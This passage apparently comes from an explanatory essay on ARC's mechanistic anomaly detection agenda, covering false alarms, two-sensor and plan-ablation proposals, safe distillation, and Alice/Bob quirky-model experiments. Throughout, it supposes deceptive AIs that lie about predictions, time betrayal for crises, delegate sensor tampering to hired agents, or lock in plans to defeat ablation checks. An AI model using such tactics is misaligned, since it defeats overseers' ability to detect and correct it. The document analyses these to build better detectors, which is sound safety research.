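All these tests assume that somebody has already found Π. ARC treats finding it as a separate problem, "tractability of explanation", next to the "tractability of discrimination" that the Fermat test puts in doubt. Solving the first problem does not always solve the second. For example, the explanation of why the Fermat test often passes fits into a sentence, but it is hard to apply to a particular number. In other cases, solving one would solve both. If a single neuron represented whether a person is in front of the camera, finding that neuron would explain most of the predicted faces and also distinguish real people from tampering. ARC does not expect to find such a neuron, but expects the same to hold for more complicated representations.

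The simplest argument that explanations are feasible to find is that they are no bigger than models. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. If some explanation of why it tends to use "happy" and "smile" together also fits into 175 billion parameters, a search through all explanations of that size would take no longer than a search through all models of that size. Real training improves a model in small steps, so the argument also requires that a small change to the model never needs a larger change to the explanation. If that holds, people could search for the explanation while they train the model.

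A counterexample comes from the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes by a few rules. A glider is a group of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. ARC imagines scientists who see only two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each fires on 0.1% of steps, so if they fired independently, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps. It does so on 0.01%, a hundred times as often, because gliders travel from A to B.

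A model can reproduce this correlation by simulating the grid, using rules that take up perhaps 200 bits. An explanation must also describe the moving pattern, and that description has no length limit. The glider fits into a block of nine cells, but another correlation might depend on a pattern of 250 cells. There are 2^250 ways to fill 250 cells and only 2^200 strings of 200 bits, so searching for the explanation would involve about a million billion times as many candidates as searching for the model. The claim that explanations are no bigger than models is therefore false.

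ARC replied that people can find such patterns by looking at what the model produces. Gliders cause a noticeable correlation only because they often appear in a random grid. If one cell in ten starts out alive, a glider of a given shape and orientation should appear about six or seven times among a million starting positions. Someone who uses as much computation to look through random grids as the model uses to simulate them should find gliders as fast as the model does. A pattern of 250 cells would almost never arise by luck, so to matter it would have to develop from smaller patterns, and the person searching could watch it develop. On this view, finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it. ARC called this plausible but offered no proof.

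The reply also assumes that people would recognize the right pattern when they saw it. A formal definition of explanation would help, since a computer could then score each candidate. But a large model does many things, and a search with a limited budget has to divide its effort among them. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi argues that solving this allocation problem is crucial for explaining anything interesting, but that it seems extremely hard and nobody knows how to do it. Allocation matters especially for MAD, because the mechanism that separates an honest output from a tampered one may contribute little to the average loss.

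In 2026 Christiano still thought there was a less than even chance that finding explanations is tractable, though he was much more confident that good explanations exist. He had some optimism because mathematicians have both found and reliably explained thousands of surprising phenomena by hand, so if gradient descent can find much more complex behaviors, a well-designed search might explain those too. He also thought that if the bet is wrong, ARC has a significant chance of finding this out within six to twelve months.

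## Harmless new situations that look just as anomalous

Even if people have found Π and can efficiently check whether it covers a given output, their detector could still be useless in practice. The argument also assumes that most harmless inputs stay covered, which is already false for the toy vault circuit.

### A defense that gets the same score as a theft

In that circuit, D contains no thefts, and the only chain in Π runs from "no theft" through "diamond safe" to a normal picture.

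Now a thief comes, and the AI stops him with a defense it has never used before. The picture is normal, so the actual loss is 0. But "no theft" is false, so the only chain in Π doesn't apply, and G estimates a loss of 1.

| | Theft stopped by a clever defense | Theft hidden by tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No theft attempted | false | false |
| Clever defense | true | false |
| Tampering | false | true |
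| Diamond safe | true | false |
| Actual loss | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate from Π | 1 | 1 |
| Gap | 1 | 1 |

If people flag every input whose gap exceeds a threshold, one below 1 flags both thefts and a higher one flags neither. A more complicated rule based on the gap would do no better, since inputs with the same gap always get the same verdict. More nights without thieves wouldn't help either. The ε rule has the same problem because neither the defense nor the tampering explains any of the behavior on D, so a plausibly good sub-explanation can leave out both.

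In a real network the gaps would probably be fractions, and the two might differ, but the one for tampering wouldn't necessarily be larger. Taping a photograph over a lens may well require less new computation than stopping a thief with unfamiliar equipment. If so, any threshold low enough to flag the tampering would also flag the defense.

Christiano raised this problem in ARC's 2022 post and considered it much more severe than false alarms on D. He thought the method could probably distinguish tampering from a clever defense (in the toy circuit, this requires some clever defenses in D), but it may also distinguish a clever defense from a night without thieves. He wrote that the detector "may work too well" and flag a creative solution as readily as tampering. It would correctly detect a new cause of the picture, but that cause could be harmless.

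Mark Xu described the practical result to Filan. Suppose there were no robbers in training, and the first one appears after deployment. The AI could stop him by building a wall, or it could manipulate the sensors. It has never done either, so naive anomaly detection flags both, and the AI basically can't act.

### New drills and nanobots

Almost every input to a large model is new in some respect, so MAD depends on the model handling most new inputs the same way it handled earlier ones. Filan asked Xu about an AI journalist that has to report on a Russian coup attempt called off after 24 hours, when nothing like it appeared in the first million samples. Xu hoped that the AI would look at its camera footage, describe it and send the article to the newspaper, as it always does. The detector should not flag this. It should flag the AI if it instead made things up or pretended that the coup had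 never happened.

Filan then replaced the journalist with an AI that commands the loyal part of the Russian army and must decide how to respond when some of its own forces turn on it, which it has never had to consider. He also imagined the devil coming to the vault and demanding to play chess for the diamond. Xu agreed that if the AI had always protected the diamond by building walls, protecting it by winning at chess would probably be a different mechanism. Xu's hope therefore seems more plausible for a model that describes new events than for one that has to deal with them.

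David Matolcsi, the former ARC employee, gives a stranger example involving nanobots, which never appear in D. After deployment, a robber builds a swarm of them to steal the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the nanobots carrying the diamond, which falls back into place before leaving the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary could classify tampering as anomalous while counting this rescue as the usual reason the diamond is safe.

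Christiano's argument about the perfect replica makes the rescue look even more anomalous. The normal explanation covers only small disturbances, and the nanobots tear the diamond off its pedestal. The diamond ends up in the right place because the AI intervened, not because the diamond stayed there. An explanation narrow enough to exclude the replica on these grounds would also exclude the rescue, even though the owner still has the original diamond.

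According to Matolcsi, the rest of ARC agrees with him that a detector based only on examples would probably flag cases like this one, but disagrees about how common such cases would be. He expects constant false alarms, whenever a robber uses a somewhat different drilling machine than usual. He has the impression that the others expect false alarms only when something more outlandish happens.

Nobody can settle this yet, because the answer depends on which explanation the detector uses. Suppose every thief in D used a drill with a top speed of 3,000 revolutions per minute, and the vault door always held. One explanation might be that the door resists drills at up to that speed. Another might derive the door's resistance from the hardness of its steel, which also covers a drill running at 3,500. Both explain D, but only the first would cause a false alarm when the faster drill fails. Matolcsi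 would be right if the algorithm finds the first explanation, and his colleagues would be right if it finds the second. Since ARC has no working algorithm, or even an idea of what one would look like, Matolcsi isn't sure it makes sense to call this a disagreement.

Researchers also have no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism and rely on intuitive judgments, as Erik Jenner and his collaborators note in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. They hope that a standard collection of example problems will partly make up for this. They also want to study how much harder detection becomes when normal inputs differ from the trusted ones. One way to do this, which the research group EleutherAI describes in *mad research update*, is to train a detector only on easy examples and test it on hard ones. Such a test can measure how well an existing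 detector works after this change, but it can't predict how a detector based on ARC's explanations would do.

At least one existing approach may flag harmless novelty. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* proposes a method that makes many small changes to a network's weights and checks whether the loss on a new input rises and falls together with the loss on trusted samples. The paper argues that a stealthy mechanism has to depend on "flat" directions, meaning changes to the weights that barely affect performance on trusted data, because otherwise it would disturb normal behavior and ordinary testing would probably catch it. But a harmless skill that no trusted sample uses could also depend on flat directions. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that the method detects out-of-distribution images. It counts this as a success, but the result also suggests that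 the method could flag inputs that are new but harmless.

### When novelty is the purpose

Even if only outlandish events caused false alarms, those might be the events for which people most need a capable AI. In a forum comment on ARC's post, Vaniver argued that wanting an AI to do things for unusual reasons is the typical important case. Keeping a diamond in a vault preserves an existing situation, whereas a safe cure for cancer would be new. Nobody could check that a new drug cures the disease "for the normal reason", because there are no earlier cures to compare it with.

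Vaniver saw a possible solution, since the answer to "is the patient healthy?" may have a normal explanation even if the cure doesn't. But this might not work for the design of a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure built around a star to collect its energy.

Christiano agreed that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason, but needn't stay healthy for the normal reason. He was less confident in his strategy for separating the two than in ARC's choice of what to work on first. He argued that ELK and deceptive alignment are already hard when the situation doesn't change, and that people probably can't say much about the harder case until they solve the simpler one. That order is reasonable, but a solution to the simpler problem might not cover the cases Vaniver considered typical.

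### One betrayal among 10,001 flags

The burden of false alarms depends on how often harmless novelties occur compared with betrayals. Suppose a model receives a million inputs, of which 10,000 are harmless novelties and one leads to a betrayal, and the detector flags all of these and nothing else. It catches the betrayal and wrongly flags only about 1% of the harmless inputs, but it leaves people with 10,001 flags to check, of which 10,000 are false alarms.

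Checking 10,000 false alarms at ten minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours, or about 42 working weeks for one person. If the reviewers judged 99% of these harmless cases correctly, they would still mistake about 100 of them for betrayals. Making the detector more sensitive can't help, because it already catches the one real betrayal. For one flag in ten to be real, false alarms would have to fall from 10,000 to nine.

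The number of flags people would have to check therefore depends on who is right in the dispute inside ARC. If only ten inputs in a million were outlandish enough to cause a false alarm, there would be 11 flags, and one person could check them in under two hours. If every unfamiliar drill caused a false alarm, 10,000 might be too low an estimate. Alek Westover's research page *MAD Agenda* assumes that many inputs after deployment will differ somewhat from those in training, and concludes that flagging a large share of them is "not an okay solution".

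Xu's whitelist would reduce the work if the 10,000 cases involved only, say, 20 harmless mechanisms. However, an AI could later use any mechanism on the whitelist to betray people without setting off the detector. An AI allowed to build nanobots to defend the vault could also use them to empty it, and whether this set off the detector would depend on how narrowly people had described the approved mechanism.

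The count also treats the betrayal as equally possible at any time. A deceptive model would do better to wait for a crisis, as in Xu's example of a robot rebellion that begins while a meteor distracts people. An honest AI also has to do many new things in a crisis, so the one real flag would probably come among unusually many false ones.

### More varied training data

The obvious remedy is to add the missing cases to D. If the training set contains thefts that a clever defense stopped, Π must include a second chain, from "clever defense" to "diamond safe". G then estimates a loss of 0 for such a theft, and the gap disappears. Tampering still has a gap of 1, as long as D contains no tampering.

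That condition is harder to meet once the data includes nights with thieves, who have a reason to tamper with the cameras. If they succeed, the cameras show the same picture as after a successful defense, so some tampered cases may end up among the trusted ones.

Suppose a training set contains 100,000 nights on which the diamond appears safe. On 5,000 of them, one of 200 kinds of defense stopped a thief, with 25 nights for each kind. On another 50, tampering hid a theft and nobody noticed. Tampering accounts for 0.0005 of the behavior on D, and each kind of defense accounts for 0.00025. If ε is large enough for a sub-explanation to leave out tampering, it is also large enough for one to leave out any single kind of defense instead. The rule therefore flags all 5,000 defended nights, so the extra data doesn't help.

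If tampering had gone unnoticed on only ten nights, its share would be 0.0001. An ε of 0.0002 would then exclude tampering and keep every kind of defense. But if people divided the same 5,000 nights among 1,000 kinds of defense, each kind would account for only 0.00005, and any ε that excluded the ten tampered nights would exclude every kind of defense too. Greater variety therefore helps only if the data also becomes cleaner, which is why Matolcsi doubts that any training set can be both diverse enough and free of misbehavior.

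People can clean the data by checking the outcome in some other way. In the vault, they could stage thefts and then open the door afterward to see whether the diamond is still there. They could confirm that the defense had worked without understanding how. This works well for cases that people can stage and verify, but they can't stage a meteor strike, and some outcomes are too complicated for them to verify no matter how hard they try. The training set would still lack the situations in which people most depend on the AI.

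Xu suggested to Filan that people could extend the data gradually. In his example, the owner of a system with five cameras adds a sixth. The old definition of a safe human refers only to the first five, so the AI would ignore the new one. People could use the five old cameras to confirm that everyone is alive, collect a new clean set with all six, and run the detector relative to that set from then on. This works only if changes are slow enough for something trustworthy to remain at every step. If somebody replaced all the cameras at once, people might lose their ability to check. Xu hadn't thought the procedure through and considered it mostly outside the scope of his current work.

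### An AI that may not try anything new

People could instead accept false alarms and forbid whatever the detector flags. Christiano thought an AI restricted this way could still outperform humans and reduce significant risks. He wrote that in many cases it could carry out solutions no person would understand, as long as the mechanism that produced the picture of the diamond stayed the same. How much the AI could do under this restriction depends on how its thinking is organized.

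This is plausible for tasks where skill matters more than originality. A vault AI that is allowed to use only locks, alarms and traps could still time them better than any human guard. But when none of these familiar defenses works, it can't stop a thief from taking the diamond.

Christiano's condition is also stricter than it sounds. In the toy circuit, a safe diamond leads to a normal picture in the same way on ordinary nights and on nights with a clever defense. The detector still flags the defense because it tests the whole chain from "no theft" to the picture. To allow clever defenses, it would have to test only the link from the safe diamond to the picture, which requires a way to locate "diamond safe" inside the model.

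Filan wondered whether the detector would also flag improvements to the sensors that people use to judge the AI. An AI that is good for people might improve those sensors by keeping people from getting sick, helping them concentrate or making electronics more reliable. Xu didn't know, but described a baseline in which the AI only protects people from outside threats, while people design better sensors and learn to interpret them entirely by themselves. They could still ask the AI for familiar things, such as a strawberry or some iron, but it was unclear to him how they could ever ask for a better camera. He wasn't sure this was a problem, but it would leave a very capable AI unable to help with its own oversight.

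### Sending flagged cases to people

The other way to handle false alarms is to let people judge each flagged case. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* treats its own detector's flags as grounds for further scrutiny rather than a final verdict. This may be enough against deceptive policies. Xu described a world in which things don't change too fast and the AI doesn't need to take new actions that people can't understand. In that world, people can take their time deciding whether an abnormal action was bad. Most flags would be false alarms, but a treacherous turn would also be flagged.

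Tools could make the review faster. Jenner and his collaborators note that many detection methods can identify what made an input's activations unusual, which may help people decide whether the anomaly was bad. In an image model, the functional-attribution method separated backdoored, adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs into clusters. Reviewers could check a few flagged inputs from each cluster instead of every one. They would still have to work out which clusters are harmless, and a betrayal that happened only once wouldn't form a cluster.

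Human review isn't enough for ELK, which has to work in unfamiliar situations. If the detector flags every unfamiliar defense, it gives no answer in the cases where people wanted one, and reviewers have only the pictures they already didn't trust. Xu thought a version of ELK limited to familiar situations wouldn't be very useful.

The same difficulty can keep reviewers from catching a deceptive policy. Christiano conceded that people may be unable to adequately supervise a case even after the detector has flagged it. In the nanobot example, reviewers would see a plan for a swarm whose physics they don't understand, and they would have no independent way to tell whether the swarm will defend the diamond or steal it. If they approve the plan, the flag hasn't helped, and if they reject it, they are back to an AI that isn't allowed to try anything new.

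Reviewing an anomaly also takes time. A thief may need only two minutes, so if the AI has to wait for a ten-minute review, it could be too late to stop the theft. If it doesn't wait, any tampering will be over before the review ends. A thief who knew about the detector could even bring an unusual drill so that the AI's response would trigger a pause. *MAD Agenda* warns that turning off an AI could itself be catastrophic if people were relying on it for something important. If a meteor were approaching, for example, people might have to choose between a plan they can't judge and no plan at all.

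## Three proposals for separating harmless novelty from tampering

Reviewers would have far less to do if the detector could tell a clever defense from tampering by itself. Both may be equally new, so the detector needs another way to distinguish them, and one sensor doesn't provide it. ARC considers the problem unfixable if people have only a camera. "The diamond is safe" is then one of many events that lead to a normal picture, and nothing distinguishes it from earlier events, such as "no thief came", or later ones, such as "light from the pedestal reached the lens". A second sensor could distinguish it from these other events.

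### A camera and a pressure plate

Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate that registers its weight. The camera and plate readings can both look normal for any of the toy circuit's three reasons: no theft, a clever defense or tampering.

The two sensors' readings share a cause, the diamond being safe, both on a quiet night and on a night when a clever defense protects it. When a thief tampers with the sensors, the diamond being safe is not what causes the readings. ARC therefore suggests defining the normal reason for the readings by the nearest cause that the two sensors share, regardless of what led to that cause.

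The proposal builds on the ε rule, which selects a sub-explanation that explains almost all of the behavior on D but as little as possible of it on x*. The behavior is now that both sensors look normal. ARC also requires the sub-explanation to explain the camera's reading and the plate's reading on x*, each on its own. Within that limit, it should still explain as little as possible of the agreement between them.

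This requires separate links for the readings and for their agreement. Covariance is a common measure of agreement, and it is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and low together. If D includes some nights when a thief openly takes the diamond, both sensors look normal when it is safe and abnormal when it is gone. Variation in the diamond's safety therefore produces covariance between the sensors. Tampering with both sensors also produces covariance, but rarely.

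In ARC's example, the search can settle on the following selection of links:

| Link | Kept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No theft → diamond safe | yes | D needs it |
| Clever defense → diamond safe | yes | the sensors need it on a defended night |
| Diamond safe → camera, diamond safe → plate | yes | D needs them |
| Variation in safety → agreement | yes | D needs it |
| Tampering → camera, tampering → plate | yes | the sensors need them on a tampered night |
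| Variation in tampering → agreement | no | D hardly needs it |

Suppose the diamond is safe on half the nights in D, somebody tampers with both sensors on one night in 10,000, and each sensor's reading is the sum of these two independent causes. Variation in safety then contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the covariance. Variation in tampering contributes about 0.0001, or 0.04% of the total. If ε is 0.001, a sub-explanation can omit the link from tampering to the agreement but not the link from safety.

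On a night when tampering hides a theft, the constraint requires the sub-explanation to include the links from tampering to each sensor, but not the link from tampering to the sensors' agreement. The agreement stays unexplained, so the rule flags the input.

On a night when a clever defense stops a thief, the plain ε rule could leave out the link from the defense to the diamond's safety, because such defenses are rare on D. The constraint forces the sub-explanation to keep that link, because the camera's normal picture would otherwise be unexplained. The diamond then counts as safe, and the link from safety to agreement, which D requires anyway, explains why the two sensors agree, so the constrained rule doesn't flag the input.

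The search can keep only links that somebody has found. If D contains no thefts, Π might not include any defenses, and then no sub-explanation could account for the camera on x*. People would have to extend Π with an explanation of x* before applying the rule.

### Explaining two readings but not their agreement

ARC thought the proposal looked plausible for simple explanations, such as those from cumulant propagation. This method tracks averages, variances and covariances through a computation step by step, and presumes that quantities are independent until an argument connects them. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* makes the same presumption in its glider example.

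Covariance describes many nights, but the rule has to judge one. If a sub-explanation accounts for the camera on x* and for the plate on x*, it seems to account for both together. To keep the agreement separate, let c and p be the readings of the camera and the plate, with 1 for normal and 0 for abnormal, and suppose each averages 0.5 on D. Then

c·p = 0.25 + 0.5(c − 0.5) + 0.5(p − 0.5) + (c − 0.5)(p − 0.5).

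When both readings are 1, each of the four terms is 0.25. The constant term is what two independent sensors would give on average. Two other terms each depend on only one sensor, c or p, and the product (c − 0.5)(p − 0.5) measures the sensors' agreement. The average of that product over all of D is the covariance.

People would still need a rule for dividing the product among its causes. The simplest rule would replace each sensor's deviation from its average with the diamond's own deviation. On a night when tampering hides a theft, the missing diamond is 0.5 below its average, and (−0.5)(−0.5) is again 0.25. This rule would attribute the whole agreement to the diamond's safety even though the diamond was stolen. A better rule would have to reflect that a missing diamond predicts two abnormal readings, not two normal ones. ARC wrote in 2022 that the proposal depends on the details of explanations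 and attributions, and mostly set the proposal aside until it had worked out those details.

The nearest shared cause may also be the wrong one. ARC suggests a test in a small simulated world with a diamond on a pressure plate, two cameras that report colors, and rocks of various colors and weights. The detector should flag cases where diamond-colored objects are in front of the cameras and an object of the diamond's weight is on the plate. But a single rock with the right color and weight could produce all three readings. If Π traces the readings to "an object of this color and weight on the plate", the rock fits Π as well as the diamond does.

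ARC notes that the real world offers far more relationships than two sensors can capture, so people could locate the diamond more precisely, and a fake would have to match more of its properties. But this might not be enough. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes an AI that secretly builds many tiny machines, which replace the objects in a room with fakes. If somebody breaks an egg, the machines simulate the sound of the shell cracking and quickly make a yolk, so no additional sensor would expose them.

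The two-sensor constraint is meant for sensor tampering and does little against a deceptive policy, because it makes the detector accept any new way of keeping the diamond safe. A deceptive AI could defend the diamond with a robot army it intends to use for a takeover. The sensors would then agree because the diamond is safe, which is the reason the detector accepts. Without the constraint, the detector would at least flag the robots as new.

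### Removing half of a plan

If someone tampers with only half the cameras, the two halves will show different things. Matolcsi describes a later ARC proposal that uses this mismatch, and thinks the two-sensor idea was its precursor.

The proposal starts with a predictor that takes a situation and a list of the AI's proposed actions, and predicts what the cameras will show. If the actions were written in English, people could delete half the sentences and run the predictor again, but they are in a code that people can't read. The proposal assumes that people have another way to find out what the predictor would expect if the AI took only some of the actions. If the predicted pictures contradict each other for any selection of actions, people reject the plan.

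For example, an honest plan might be to lock the door and sound an alarm. If the AI leaves out the lock, a thief may take the diamond, but the pictures are still consistent because every camera shows an empty pedestal. A tampering plan might put a photograph of the diamond over each of two cameras while a thief takes it. If the AI leaves out one photograph, one camera shows a diamond and the other shows an empty pedestal.

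With ten cameras and one photograph for each, there are 1,024 possible selections of photographs, and only two, all ten and none, give consistent pictures. The test also doesn't flag novelty itself. Carrying out only half of the nanobot rescue might lose the diamond, but all the cameras would show the loss.

Matolcsi first objects that nobody knows how to do this in a principled way. He supports experiments that use cruder methods, such as randomly deleting parts of the coded actions or adding noise to the AI's activations, and then check for signs of tampering. But he doesn't see why ARC's explanations would be especially useful for this. As far as he knows, nobody at ARC had a concrete proposal for using them to delete parts of a plan.

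The number of selections is another obstacle. A plan with 30 actions has more than a billion (2^30), and each extra action doubles the number. Matolcsi isn't very worried, because he expects some efficient search to work. He is clearly right in a simple case. Suppose a plan fakes two cameras, and each fake needs all 15 of its own actions. If people keep each action with a probability of one half, only about one selection in 16,000 leaves exactly one camera faked. But if they remove a single action, they spoil one fake and leave the other intact, so the first attempt exposes the plan.

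An AI could protect its plan against small changes. ARC describes an AI that first commits to a code number calculated from its next 50,000 actions. It then installs a device that cuts the power to its motors if its actions don't match the number. Changing action 34,279, for example, would prevent the tampering, so nobody would see a half-finished version. A search through all selections of actions could still succeed by removing the device as well, but a search that changes one action at a time would fail.

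ARC calls this an extreme case. In a more realistic case, the environment is chaotic and the AI has to prepare early for what it does later. A change at step 17 might then alter what is possible at step 140, so removing one action would disrupt the whole plan instead of leaving half of it in place.

### Hired help and honest guards

Even a complete search would give some wrong verdicts. In the table below, an "empty" camera is one that shows an empty pedestal.

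| What the AI plans | Result of the whole plan | Result of part of it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door and sound an alarm | both cameras show the diamond | both show the diamond, or both are empty | accept |
| Fake both cameras during a theft | both show the diamond | one shows the diamond, one is empty | reject |
| Hire people to fake both cameras | both show the diamond | both show the diamond, or both are empty | accept |
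| Guard the diamond and both cameras from a thief who attacks all three | both show the diamond | one shows the thief's fake, one is empty | reject |

The test accepts the hired helpers because the AI's own plan has no separate step for each camera. Its single decision to hire them determines whether both cameras are faked or neither is. The same problem arises if the AI builds another AI to do the tampering.

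The Alignment Research Center concedes that an AI always has the simple option of building an outside agent to tamper with the sensors, but it is reluctant to give up on a method for that reason. People can often deal with outside agents separately, for example by supervising the AI's actions closely and looking for signs of delegation. Such supervision would be harder if the actions were in a code nobody could read.

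As Matolcsi understands it, ARC hopes to remove parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation of why the hired helpers succeed would include "they will tamper with the first camera" and "they will tamper with the second camera". Removing one of these should give contradictory pictures, even though the AI took only one action.

Matolcsi never understood how this would work. When an honest AI protects the diamond, it succeeds partly because gravity is constant. He doesn't know whether deleting that fact from the explanation would make the predicted pictures contradictory. If it did, the test would reject honest plans too. The explanation may also have no part that covers only some of the cameras. "The helpers want every camera to show a diamond, and they are competent" accounts for all the cameras at once, so removing it affects them all.

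The last row of the table shows a false alarm. A thief tries to steal the diamond and fake both cameras, and the AI protects all three. Suppose people remove the actions that protect the diamond and the second camera. The thief then takes the diamond, the first camera shows the empty pedestal, and the second shows the thief's fake. The pictures contradict each other, so the test rejects the AI's honest plan. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no proposed solution. He considers it somewhat serious, but is more worried that nobody knows how to implement the method.

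An honest plan can fail even if nobody attacks the cameras. Suppose the AI moves the diamond to a safer pedestal and turns both cameras to follow it. If only one camera turns, it shows the diamond while the other shows the old, empty pedestal.

This method can expose a deceptive policy only if the policy tampers with several sensors and the predictor is honest. An AI that steals the diamond and lets every camera show the loss leaves no contradiction. A deceptive predictor, such as the one that wants paperclips, could lie about every partial plan as consistently as it lies about the whole plan.

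### A slow model that defines the right answer

The two-sensor constraint and the removal test are both meant to separate harmless novelty from tampering. ARC often avoids having to make that distinction by assuming that people have a second model they trust. The trusted model is s, for "slow", and the untrusted one is f, for "fast". Both learned the same task on D and give similar answers there, but people don't trust f to behave as well on unfamiliar inputs.

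The model s might reach its answers through long written reasoning, while f has learned to answer without it. Training a fast model to reproduce a slow model's answers is called distillation. ARC uses the term *safe distillation* for the problem of predicting what s would answer on a new input without running s.

ARC states it in two steps. First, people look for arguments Π that explain why the models agree on D, which means that

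G(average of ‖f(x) − s(x)‖² over D | Π)

should be low. The double bars stand for the distance between the two outputs. Then, for a new input x*, they calculate

G(s(x*) | Π, f's computation on x*).

This is an estimate of the trusted answer based on what happens inside f. It should be close to f(x*) if the reason for the agreement on D still applies, but may differ if it doesn't.

For example, suppose f is the predictor whose goal is paperclips, and s is an honest but slower predictor. On D, f computes what the camera will show and reports it, and s gives the same answer. On x*, f computes that the pedestal will be empty but reports a diamond. The true prediction is still among f's intermediate results. If Π identifies that intermediate result as the reason the two models agreed on D, G can use its value on x* to estimate that s would predict an empty pedestal.

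MAD would only flag the lie, but safe distillation would also recover the correct answer. It can do this because the trusted model, s, gives the problem a definite answer. A new way of stopping a thief is harmless if s would also have chosen it, however strange it looks.

Running s every time could take too long. Suppose f takes one second per input and s takes an hour. Running s on a million inputs would then take about 114 years on one machine. Running it on a random 1% of them would miss a single betrayal 99% of the time. With a good estimate, people could run s only when the estimate differed from f's output. Checking a false alarm would take an hour of computing, and nobody would have to judge a plan they didn't understand.

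The method is limited by what s can do. If f invents a nanobot defense that s could never have found, the two answers will differ even though f is honest. They may also differ when there are several good answers, for example if f would lock the door and s would sound an alarm.

A slow checker could handle differences of this kind. Let C be a trusted network that examines an output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. ARC gives a similar formula for this case, where M is the model under test:

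G(C(M(x*)) | Π, M's computation on x*).

The model could then choose any defense that C would accept. But C would have to understand the nanobots well enough to judge them.

Matolcsi describes safe distillation as a way to address deceptive policies, and it is the most useful of these ideas against them. It also helps against sensor tampering, but only if s detects the tampering. If s misidentifies a photograph as a diamond, a correct estimate of its answer will contain the same mistake.

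### Agreement without corresponding parts

It is less clear how knowing s would help people find Π. Matolcsi says he and perhaps others at ARC had a vague idea of matching circuits in f with circuits in s that play the same role. The matched circuits in f could then reveal what s would output. He is very pessimistic about finding such matches.

Matolcsi's hardest example is chess. Let f be a strong neural network and let s be minimax, a procedure that searches all possible continuations and chooses the best move, assuming the opponent always does the same. If each side has about 30 legal moves, looking just ten moves ahead (five for each side) produces about 590 trillion continuations. The two programs often choose the same move, and people would want to know when f deliberately plays a bad one. But Matolcsi can't imagine which of f's activations would correspond to parts of that search.

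One reason for the agreement might be that f has learned how much each piece is worth. Minimax doesn't use piece values if it searches to the end of the game. The relative value of a queen and a pawn is a regularity that emerges from the rules, and it may have no short derivation. ARC uses this example in its list of unsolved subproblems. Some of a model's weights may have no explanation except that training tuned them to match an average, and a good notion of explanation has to allow for that.

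This is hard to reconcile with ARC's ban on sampling. Winer accepts samples as evidence about the outside world, but chess is a set of exact rules, so the value of a queen isn't a fact about the outside world in that sense. If Π may assume that queens are valuable because they usually help players win, someone has to explain why Π may not also assume that f is honest because it usually has been.

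Despite this objection, detection may still be possible in chess. If f computes an honest evaluation of each move and then overrides it, people might notice the override without matching anything in f to minimax. But they would then be relying on f's own structure and on examples of its normal play, as ordinary MAD does, and s would have contributed little. This is close to Matolcsi's conclusion that, even with a trusted model, people would have to solve the general problem of detecting anomalies from examples.

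He doubts that less extreme cases would be much easier. The fast model might answer in a single pass through its network while the slow one writes out a long chain of thought. If the models can also use a search engine or consult people, the reason they agree depends partly on what is on the web and how those people respond, which nobody could derive from either model's weights.

### Why not just use the distilled model?

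In an online discussion of MAD, one commenter asked why anyone would use distillation to detect anomalies when they could simply use the distilled model. Suppose a small model m imitates a larger model M. People could run both and output M's answer only when it is close to m's. Or they could run only m, which would take less compute and always give them an answer. The commenter granted that M's answers might be better but thought that distillation was preferable overall.

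Another participant agreed that it would be, if MAD only compared outputs. But part of the hope for MAD is that it will flag a difference only when it comes from a different immediate cause. Suppose M predicts a 70% chance of a theft and m predicts 50%. A detector that allows a gap of 10 percentage points would reject M's answer, even if M were simply better at forecasting. If people could verify that M had reached 70% in its usual way, they could accept a larger gap and keep the better forecast.

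The commenter's suggestion also assumes that the smaller model is safe to use. In ARC's version, the distilled model is f, the model people don't trust. It may have learned to match s only on D, so always using its answer would leave the original problem unsolved.

If ARC could estimate s(x*) reliably from f's computation, the estimator would be a safe, distilled version of s. People could then use its answers directly, without needing to flag anything. They might still keep f for inputs on which it is better than s, but on those inputs they couldn't tell from the trusted answer whether f had found a better plan or betrayed them.

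## What experiments on language models have found

Nobody can yet find Π for a language model, so experimenters instead fit a simpler statistical description to the model's internal activations on trusted inputs, and flag new inputs whose activations don't match it. This description is not an explanation in ARC's sense, because it captures what the activations on D look like but not how they lead to good answers. It also assumes that unexamined inputs will resemble the sample, and ARC bans extrapolating from samples.

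The experiments therefore can't settle whether ARC's version of MAD would work, but they give evidence on whether a new cause can be detected inside a model and distinguished from harmless novelty.

### Measuring distance from the trusted inputs

One widely used detector has four steps:

1. Run the model on the trusted inputs and record the activations at one layer. Each input becomes a list of numbers.
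2. Calculate the mean of these lists, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much each number varies and which numbers vary together.
3. Run the model on the new input x*, record its activations a, and calculate their Mahalanobis distance from the mean, √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).
4. Flag x* if the distance is above a threshold. People might choose the distance that only 5% of a second trusted sample exceeds.

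Suppose a layer has two neurons, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation on D is 0.9. If a new input gives both neurons the value 2, its Mahalanobis distance is about 2.1. If it gives one neuron 2 and the other −2, the distance is about 8.9. The second distance is larger because the two neurons usually rise and fall together on D, though neither value is especially unusual by itself.

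Most studies report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking every anomalous input above every normal one gives an AUROC of 1.

### Models that make mistakes for Bob

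Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, created models that had two known ways of answering. They prepared 12 sets of two-choice questions and trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. For example, the faulty rule for whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere was to say yes if the city's longitude was greater than 0. They trained eight base models separately on each set, which produced 96 "quirky" models.

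Bob's rule often gives the right answer. Tokyo, for example, has a positive longitude and is in the Northern Hemisphere, so the model says yes for both Alice and Bob. It does so for different reasons, and MAD is supposed to detect this kind of difference.

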